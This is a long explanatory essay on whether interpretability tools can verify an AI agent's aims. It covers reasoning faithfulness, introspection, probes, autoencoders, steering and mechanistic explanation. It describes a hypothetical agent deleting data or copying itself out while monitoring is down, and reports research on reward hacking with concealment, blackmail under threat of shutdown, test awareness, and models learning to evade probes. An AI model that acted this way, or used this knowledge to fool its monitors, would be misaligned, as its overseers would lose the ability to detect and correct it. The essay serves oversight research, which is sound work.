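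Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, it probably didn't depend on that step, but if it changes to match the mistake, the step mattered. *Lie to Me* adds that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single score for a model can mislead.

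Researchers at METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" by such tests. The case is strongest when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. Smith and colleagues think the written reasoning of current models is a sound basis for judging whether an action was deceptive, but warn that it may not remain a complete solution.

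The strong control claim about the server agent covers both kinds of action. The agent can destroy customer data with one command, and it may not need to write any reasoning first. Copying itself to outside machines would take many steps, including finding passwords and working around failures, and the agent would probably have to write down some of the plan. A company that reads the agent's reasoning therefore has a better chance of catching an attempt to copy itself than an attempt to destroy data. Even a plan the agent needs to write may list the steps without giving their purpose.

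Reading a model's reasoning also helps only as long as the reasoning includes the key factors behind what the model does. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out some of these factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. Anthropic's models sometimes leave out that they are aware of being tested.

Training can make the problem worse. If a developer penalises certain words, the words may disappear while their influence on the outcome continues through the tone, as in the loan model. If developers reward reasoning only for leading to right answers, it could also drift into a shorthand that people can't read. Marks and colleagues expect the reasoning to stay readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's thinking, because the Assistant thinks in ordinary language. They see no such reason if the model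 treats it as a scratchpad for calculations, and they don't know which way the model treats it.

### Asking the system about itself

Staff could also ask the agent whether it knew that the monitoring was down, but a true report and a plausible invention can look exactly alike. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) got around this by planting a known concept for the model to report. He added the pattern of activations that goes with the concept to the model's activations, then asked whether the model noticed anything. After one such injection, according to VentureBeat, Claude reported "something that feels like an intrusive thought about 'betrayal'".

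In some conditions the models noticed the injected concept and named it correctly. They also had some ability to recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they had read. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and depend on context.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injected concepts at a moderate rate and never reported an injection that hadn't happened. Detection was strongest when the model was playing its usual assistant character, which suggests that post-training brings out most of the ability. Large open models can detect an injection without identifying the concept, and then tend to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". The ability may be trainable, since *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model, with 7 billion weights, that learned to report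 injected concepts, including some that weren't in its training.

These results are evidence that a model doesn't invent everything it reports about itself, but they only concern concepts that are active when the model is asked. To explain a deletion, the agent would have to report which of its many active states led to the command. If it had a hidden aim, it would have to be willing to reveal it and able to report something that may not be active at all. Better introspection would help the company understand an honest agent, but it might also help a dishonest agent keep its false explanations consistent.

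Lindsey could mark the answers right or wrong because he had put the concept in the model himself. Researchers can try the same approach with goals by training a model to have a particular one and then questioning it. Smith and colleagues think such models are promising for research, but point out that researchers still have to establish that the training produced the intended goal rather than a habit of acting as if the model had it.

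## What do reading and changing a system's internal states show?

A developer with access to the weights can examine what the server agent's network computes, as well as what the agent reports about itself. The developer can record the agent's activations during a job and check them for signs of an aim the agent never mentions. It can also change the activations and see whether the agent behaves differently.

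### Four ways to read activations

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a formula that turns the activations at one layer into a single score. Researchers sort examples into two groups, such as harmful and harmless replies, and record the activations h₁, h₂, … for each example. They then choose weights so that

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

is above zero for one group and below zero for the other. The company might want a probe that detects whether the agent has noticed that its monitoring is down. To build it, the developer would need recordings of jobs with and without working monitoring. If the monitoring in those recordings only ever failed at night, the probe might really be detecting night-time jobs.

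Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without sorting any examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a network that learns to convert its input into an internal code and then rebuild the input from that code. A sparse autoencoder can use only a small part of its code at a time, so it learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a sparse autoencoder could score just as well if nobody could make sense of its features. Researchers usually check a name by using it to predict when the feature will be active, but a name that describes something merely correlated with the feature can also pass this check.

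An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model had learned to help users guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the word and the aim. Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers, such as questions about instructions they gave the model but hid from the oracle. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. If so, anyone with the transcript could answer the questions equally well.

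Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for a question. They start with copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations h from a single point in a text and writes a short description of them. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations, producing ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers score the pair by comparing this error with the error from always guessing the average activations:

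score = 1 − (average error of the reconstruction) / (average error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The natural language autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text while their scores went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied on the ordinary meaning of the words.

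The descriptions still contain many false details, and further training doesn't make these rarer. One description of a rhyme about a carrot quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. The method also takes too much computation to apply to the whole of a long job, because it produces about 500 fragments of text for every point it describes.

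### Information that is present and information that is used

A model that screens job applications may represent each applicant's gender without letting it affect the scores. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use this example to separate the concepts a model represents from the concepts it relies on. A probe can find the concepts a model represents, but finding those it relies on requires asking whether the score would change if the applicant's gender were different and everything else stayed the same.

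Two features can look nearly identical but affect a model's answers differently. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel and colleagues asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were both active on the word "green" and linked to green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect, because it mostly fed into later features for the numerical codes that web designers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

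They then took ten groups of similar-looking features, each with only one feature that would change the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing would average 0.5. With the usual descriptions of the features, Opus scored about 0.45, so those descriptions give little guidance about what the features do. When it was also shown which later features each one fed into, it scored 0.355.

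The server agent's job includes fixing broken programs, so it has an innocent reason to track whether its monitoring is working. Even a probe that detected this knowledge with perfect accuracy would not show whether the knowledge affects which folders the agent deletes.

Readings of test awareness have the same gap. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed Claude to be aware of a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed the model's activations towards or away from test awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond the same way, so the evidence doesn't establish that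 the state is a belief about being tested. Even if the state is such a belief, the percentages don't measure how often it changed what the model did.

Šekrst and Geld trace the problem to the way natural language autoencoders learn. Suppose a description states that some activations occur around words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activations from the first claim alone, in which case the second could be false without lowering the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. But they tested only claims about the text the model had read, not about what it was thinking.

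### Predicting what an edit will do

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools help predict what a model will do. They built an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and identifies what triggers it.

CHIVE first collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour now occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

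An investigator asked Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, because it adds the second input to a random number below the first. Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

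Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, not the investigator's explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn each result into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out results in between.

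Another AI system, the predictor, reads the transcript and gives the probability that a claim is true. Some predictors can also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. These tools can only read activations, because a predictor that could change the prompt could run the experiment itself. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

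| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model either, or when the researchers allowed more consultations. The researchers also had another Claude model spend a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

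The predictors did use the tools. In one case, Gemma recommended a program called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation after a reminder that chatbots reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations contained nothing about which programs can generate text, so the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder would make no difference.

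In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer, the descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues examined what the natural language autoencoder's descriptions left out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but the predictor already had this information from the transcript. They stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by 0.001. The tool also made the predictor more likely to predict no effect. The predictor's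 accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, which roughly cancelled out.

The experiment has limits that its designers acknowledge. Anyone who can run the model could try the edit, but developers mostly want these tools for questions that no such experiment can settle. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a plan to fool a grader might leave clearer traces. The experiment also excluded methods that change activations or analyse the weights, and nobody knows how high a perfect reader of activations would score. Still, if a tool fails on simple causes that people can check, there is little reason to trust it on hidden ones.

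In the blog version of *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply this to their employer, Anthropic. Anthropic has stated in its safety reports, for example, that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" and checking them with interventions where possible.

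CHIVE was more useful as a source of training data. Karvonen and colleagues used it to train two models to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved a great deal on cases they hadn't seen, including prompts from a different source and the kind of hint test used to check written reasoning. On the new cases they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when reading the same transcripts, though Opus 4.8 is a much stronger model than the smaller of the two.

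The models did not necessarily learn to look inside themselves, because a different model trained on the same data about the first one predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. Models trained to explain themselves in their own words gave explanations that helped weak readers predict what would happen but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

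### Why the same tool can succeed in an audit

Three months before CHIVE, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that natural language autoencoders helped uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it did so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that such systems give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI auditor had to find the common motive behind dozens of these habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% without one, even with other tools for reading activations.

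The two results are compatible because the auditor and the predictor were answering different questions. A request for an omelette recipe doesn't suggest a flawed scoring system, so if the activations at that point refer to such a system, the auditor has learned something it couldn't get from the transcript. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was usually visible, and the predictor had to decide which of many visible things it was.

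In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small open model Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was and what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Its activations therefore contained information that it failed to report when asked directly.

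They also tested whether the descriptions showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on this task stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their improvements to the method raised the scores. They suggest this may be because activations carry little information about counterfactuals. That would make sense, because a set of activations comes from one run on one input, and what the model would have done with a different input depends on how its weights would have processed that input.

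The auditor still missed the motive 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. A version that read a later layer produced descriptions of individual habits but never of the motive behind them. Researchers had implanted the motive through narrow training, which tends to leave unusually visible traces in the activations, so an aim that emerged during ordinary training might be harder to spot.

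Some of the tool's other successes may depend less on reading activations than they seem to. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned the language well before the reply began, which led the researchers to look for faulty training examples. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. But when Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models only a description of this behaviour, the models named the correct cause in their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

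The server company could therefore use these tools to look for aims that nobody suspected. If a description of the agent's activations during a routine deletion mentioned avoiding detection, staff would have a very good reason to investigate. They would learn much less from finding no such mention, because the tool can miss an aim that is present.

### Changing a state and watching what happens

Steering an activation means adding a chosen pattern v to the network's activations while it runs:

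h → h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever the pattern represents, and a negative one suppresses it. Changing the state this way is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so it can provide the causal evidence that readings lack.

In Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Goel and colleagues used it to study how a model withholds information. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

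A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, which suggests that the model had not lost track of which answer was true. The parts of the network that normally carry the chosen answer forward no longer reliably picked out the correct one, so the problem arose earlier and was not a last-moment swap of a correctly selected answer.

The researchers then found a feature that is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers something safer instead. Together with features that detect harmful phrases, it interfered with selecting the correct answer. Suppressing this one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

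That is strong evidence that the feature helps to cause the wrong answers, but weaker evidence that the researchers have found the whole mechanism. If harm detection on the correct answer drives the effect, suppressing it there should also restore accuracy, but it didn't consistently. Making the wrong answer look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that the network spreads its assessment of harm across many layers. They also found influences on the feature that their dictionary of features didn't capture.

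They don't yet know where the behaviour came from. The network answered every question correctly before post-training, with or without the harmful statement. Post-training may have created the mechanism or put an existing one to a new use.

Suppressing the feature is also an odd kind of control. It stops the model from withholding the right answer from someone who has announced a plan to hurt people, and a developer may well want that answer withheld. The same feature seems to play a part when the model declines to diagnose a user's symptoms, and a similar pattern appeared when it offered a legitimate invoice template instead of a fake one. Suppressing the feature everywhere could weaken those responses too. The 93% result covers only the 129 questions, and a claim of control would need to cover the rest of the model's work.

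### When explanation and control come apart

Knowing where a network stores a fact may give little guidance about where to edit it. Researchers had located facts with a method called causal tracing. For example, they would scramble the words "Space Needle" in a sentence about where the tower is, so that the network could no longer answer "Seattle", and then restore its original activations a few at a time. If restoring a certain layer brought the answer back, they concluded that the fact was stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues edited weights at different layers and found that these locations gave almost no guidance about where an edit would work best. Edits at other layers were often just as successful.

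Causal tracing can still correctly show where restoring information is enough to recover an answer, but an editor needs to know where changing the weights will alter that answer without damaging others. Success at either task doesn't establish what normally produces the answer.

Developers can also change behaviour without any such explanation. *AxBench*, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared ways of making two Gemma models include a given concept in their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method of steering activations they tested, including steering with features from sparse autoencoders. If the server company wants its agent to ask before deleting anything, it should probably start by putting that instruction in the prompt.

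Unlike steering, though, prompting depends on the model's willingness to follow the instruction. A model that suspects it is being tested may keep suspecting it even when told otherwise. With steering, researchers can suppress the suspicion directly, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers still have to choose carefully which features to steer. In work from May 2026, Goel and colleagues looked for features related to desperation in a test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has compromising information about the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail anyone, but strengthening one feature made it resort to blackmail. Several other features had much the same descriptions by the usual methods but had no effect, apparently because they were connected to discussing desperation rather than acting on it. A company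 that monitored those features to guard against blackmail would have been tracking ones that did not influence it.

Steering can also be unreliable and produce odd results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in a description of the model's activations, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the network. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activations outright had no effect, although it worked on the older Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. Steering that works half the time is enough to show that a plan exists, but it would be a poor way to stop an agent from deleting backups.

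### Training against a reading

If a probe detects bad behaviour, a developer can penalise the model during training whenever the probe's score is high. This could reduce the behaviour, but it could also make the probe less informative.

Suppose a probe for concealment leaves 95% of honest agents unflagged, along with 10% of agents that are hiding something. If the company thinks its agent is equally likely to be either kind, seeing no flag raises the probability that the agent is honest from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. Now suppose the developer trains every agent until the probe stops flagging it, without making any of them more honest. The probe then flags no agents of either kind, so seeing no flag leaves the probability at 50%.

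*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result. Researchers used probes that stayed fixed during training to penalise models for complying with harmful requests. The models' activations soon moved to the safe side of the probes' boundary, but much of the harmful behaviour remained. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed, harmful replies became much rarer. In a separate experiment on honesty, a model trained this way also lied less. New probes fitted after training could detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes could before training.

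The models' behaviour improved, but not always in the way a person would have designed. They rarely refused harmful requests and often misread them as harmless ones. One model, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

Fel and colleagues describe three ways in which training can defeat a probe. It may move the concept to a different pattern of activations, where a new probe can find it. It may erase the concept from the probed layer. Or it may keep the concept in a form that no linear probe can detect. As an example of the third, suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1. They have the same sign when the agent is hiding something and opposite signs when it isn't, and each is positive half the time in both cases. No weighted sum of the two separates the cases, but their product is +1 when the agent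 is hiding something and −1 when it isn't. Fel and colleagues stress that none of this requires an intention to hide, because gradient descent makes whatever changes lower the loss.

The result depends heavily on how the developer uses the score. The developer can use it only as a reward, so that training makes high-scoring replies less likely, or can run gradient descent through the probe, which directly rewards any change in the activations that lowers the score. In the runs that Fel and colleagues examined, the original probe stayed largely reliable under the first approach but could become much worse under the second. Newly fitted linear probes recovered the concept in most cases. An earlier study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), also found that retrained probes could still detect toxicity, though toxicity is easy to see in the output without a probe.

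In another version of the experiment on harmful requests, Fel and colleagues had an unchanged copy of the original model read the replies of the model in training, and calculated the reward from the copy's activations. This produced less harmful behaviour for the same usefulness than the constantly updated probes did, and left the trained model easier to monitor. The model in training couldn't lower the score by rearranging its own activations, because the score came from another network. But that network sees only the text, so the method offers little help with an aim that leaves no sign in what the model writes.

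These results count against the rule, defended by the critic Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should never train on such readings. The difficulty remains for hidden aims, because researchers need examples they know to be harmful or dishonest to fit a new probe. They have plenty of harmful replies, but no one has a collection of recordings from capable agents secretly planning to escape control, except from models in which researchers planted that aim.

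The server company could ask the developer to keep one probe out of training and use it only for checking. If the probe used in training stopped flagging the agent while the other continued to, that would suggest the agent had learned to evade the first. The second probe would also lose its value if the developer discarded every version it flagged and trained again, because the version that finally passed might only be the first one the probe failed to catch.

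## Can reverse-engineering the computation supply the missing understanding?

The developer might learn from a probe that the server agent's network has registered a monitoring failure, but not what the network does with that information. To find out, the developer could try to reverse-engineer the network, which means identifying the parts involved in a behaviour, working out what each one does, and showing how they produce the behaviour together. Researchers call the result a mechanistic explanation.

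If the server agent computes the folder score described earlier, one group of features might track size and another age. Later weights might combine the two, and a layer after that might turn the highest score into a delete command. Such an explanation predicts the effects of changes inside the network. For example, if the developer switched off the features for age, the agent should start deleting the biggest folder.

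### One fault or the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires an explanation of this kind for the system as a whole. Most research on explainable AI, they write, offers a separate tool for each question. One tool, LIME, fits a simple formula to a single decision and ranks the inputs that mattered most. Others tell an applicant which changes to their application would have led to a different decision. These tools are useful, but people can't use them to predict how a system will behave in new conditions. Kästner and Crook also point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to properly understand the systems' capacities and limitations.

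Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A tool that highlights the important parts of an image would have pointed to the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the network found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a system with a similar weakness scanning for weapons at an airport.

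The example supports a more modest conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw. Researchers explained this weakness by finding one kind of unit, while most of CLIP remained unexplained. That may be enough for a company that wants to repair a known fault. But a company that wants to claim that no such fault remains has to know about the rest of the network too, and Kästner and Crook's argument is much stronger for that purpose.

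### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have come close to fully explaining some very small networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer network that adds whole numbers and starts again from zero after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. For example, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 − 113 = 7.

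The network turned out to work rather like a clock. It represents each number as a position on a circle and combines two positions by adding their angles. It uses several circles at once, and a step of 1 moves k marks round the circle, where k differs from circle to circle. Each possible answer c then gets a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The right answer scores 1 on every circle, since a + b − c is then zero or a multiple of 113. A wrong answer can score close to 1 on one circle but not on all of them. For 100 + 20, the wrong answer 15 is off by 8. On a circle with k = 14, that error amounts to 112 marks, almost a full turn, so 15 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the error amounts to more than two full turns and puts 15 nearly opposite the right answer, so it scores −0.99. Its total over these two circles is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network used these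 two values of k and three others.

Nanda and colleagues found this pattern in the weights and activations. To test it, they removed the five circles and the network failed, but it did well when they removed everything else. The explanation also cleared up a puzzle about training. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, and only much later, quite suddenly, began to get the other sums right. Measurements based on the circles showed the general method forming gradually, well before the test results improved. Developers would like similar advance warning of a dangerous ability.

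Later the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different method for the same sums. Instead of adding the angles, a "pizza" network finds the point midway between the two positions and uses its direction. When the two positions are nearly opposite, the midpoint is too close to the centre to give a clear direction. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on the others. Small changes in a network's design or its random starting weights can determine which method it learns, and some networks use both at once.

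Both kinds of network give the right sums, so nobody could tell them apart by checking their answers. But they have different weak points and would respond differently to damage. A developer who had carefully explained one version of the server agent would therefore have to check whether the explanation still held for the next version, even if both passed every test.

### Tracing a production model

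These networks do one small task, and there are only 12,769 possible sums. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was then selling, by drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output.

A language model's attention layers move information from one place in the text to another, and the layers between them process the information at each place. Individual units in those processing layers often seem to do several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for these layers, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output. They then dropped the features and connections that contributed little, and grouped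 the remaining features by hand.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", along with a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

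A graph also leaves a lot out. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, so the researchers add the error back in as extra nodes, which they can't interpret. They also take the attention patterns from the original model as given, so the graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one part of the text and not another. If the server agent overlooks a warning halfway down a long alert, the reason may lie in how the model computed those patterns.

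Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, they found that the model plans rhymes in advance, but they identified features for the planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the substitute model may have had no feature for the word.

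The researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing the original model. In these tests, they hold the activations up to a chosen layer at fixed values, so some of the effects they measure in those early layers match the graph automatically. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, as with Sacramento. But this confirms only that the Texas features matter for this prompt, and the company would need to know what those features do in a million others.

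### Swapping what shouldn't matter

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, proposed causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Hubinger also considered. Researchers must first specify, as part of their explanation, which differences between inputs matter to each part of the network. They then replace a part's activations with those from another input that, according to the explanation, should make no difference to that part. If the explanation is right, the network should behave as before.

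Suppose the developer's explanation is that a folder's name matters to the server agent only if it contains the word "backup". The tester can take the activations that carry the name "invoices_2019" and replace them with those for "logs_march", and the agent should still delete the same folder. If it now chooses another one, the name matters in some way that the explanation omits. The tester does this throughout the network at once and compares the loss with that of the untouched network and a fully scrambled one:

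share recovered = (L_scrambled − L_scrubbed) / (L_scrambled − L_original)

If the loss is 0.1 for the original network, 2.1 for the scrambled network and 0.3 after scrubbing, the explanation recovers 1.8 of the 2.0 difference in loss, or 90%.

A useless explanation can easily get a perfect score. The developer could claim that every part of the network depends on every detail of its input. No two inputs would then count as equivalent, so the tester could never swap anything and the network would behave exactly as before. Similarly, an explanation that names the whole network always passes simpler tests of sufficiency, in which researchers keep the named parts, remove the rest and check that the behaviour survives. Researchers therefore also have to check whether each part is necessary and whether the explanation is simpler than the network. One approach, compact proofs, measures simplicity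 by how short a proof the explanation makes possible.

The score is an average, so Hubinger's warning about rare failures applies to it too. A company that wants a worst-case guarantee would have to look at the largest change on any single job.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way of checking whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it, the algorithm has to respond to interventions in the same way as the network. If a researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result into the algorithm's terms, this should give the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm:

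translate(network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

They illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

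To test whether a network works this way, a researcher might show it two apples followed by a plum and a fig. B₁ is "match" and B₂ is "differ", so the answer is no. The researcher then runs the network on an example that starts with a pear and a lemon, copies the activations that supposedly carry B₁, and puts them into the original run. In the algorithm, B₁ would now be "differ", like B₂, so the network should switch to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

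Geiger and others tried this on a network trained to do the task and found no groups of neurons that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They did find a match after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new axes that each combine many neurons. A car driving north-east changes both its coordinates on a map with north and east axes, but only one if the axes are turned by 45 degrees. Similarly, a variable spread over many neurons can lie along a single new axis.

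Deciding how much translation to allow is difficult. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two wires. One carries B₁, and the other carries the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. No wire carries B₂, but its value follows from the other two: if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match as well. Under a flexible enough translation, this circuit carries out the three-step algorithm. But changing the B₁ wire would not change the answer, because nothing in the circuit uses that wire. To imitate a change in B₁, someone would have to change the other wire too. A developer who relied on the algorithm and tried to control the circuit by editing B₁ would therefore fail.

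### Knowing every transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods for finding mechanisms by applying them to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's behaviours.

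Engineers already know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the right answer. They removed transistors one at a time and found some that seemed necessary for only one of the games. Each of these transistors is a simple switch that helps with basic operations that one game happened to need and the others didn't. No part of the chip is devoted to Donkey Kong, so a neuroscientist who called some of them the "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken. Other methods picked up real patterns in the chip's activity, but they didn't bring Jonas and Kording close to an engineer's explanation in terms of registers, adders and instructions.

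Researchers who study neural networks have better access to their subject than neuroscientists do. They can record and change anything in a network, and transplant activations from one run to another. Geiger and colleagues begin by imagining this sort of access to a brain, and note that many philosophers and scientists have argued that even then we might be far from understanding thought. The chip that Jonas and Kording studied gives some reason for hope, though, because good explanations of it exist. Jonas and Kording had every measurement they could want but lacked the right concepts.

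Unlike the chip, a network can sometimes make up for the loss when researchers remove one of its parts, an effect called self-repair. If the developer switches off the component that issues the server agent's delete commands and a second component takes over, the first will appear never to have mattered. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that effects like self-repair made him less optimistic that people could get reliable answers even with reasonable shortcuts.

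### Several explanations that pass the same tests

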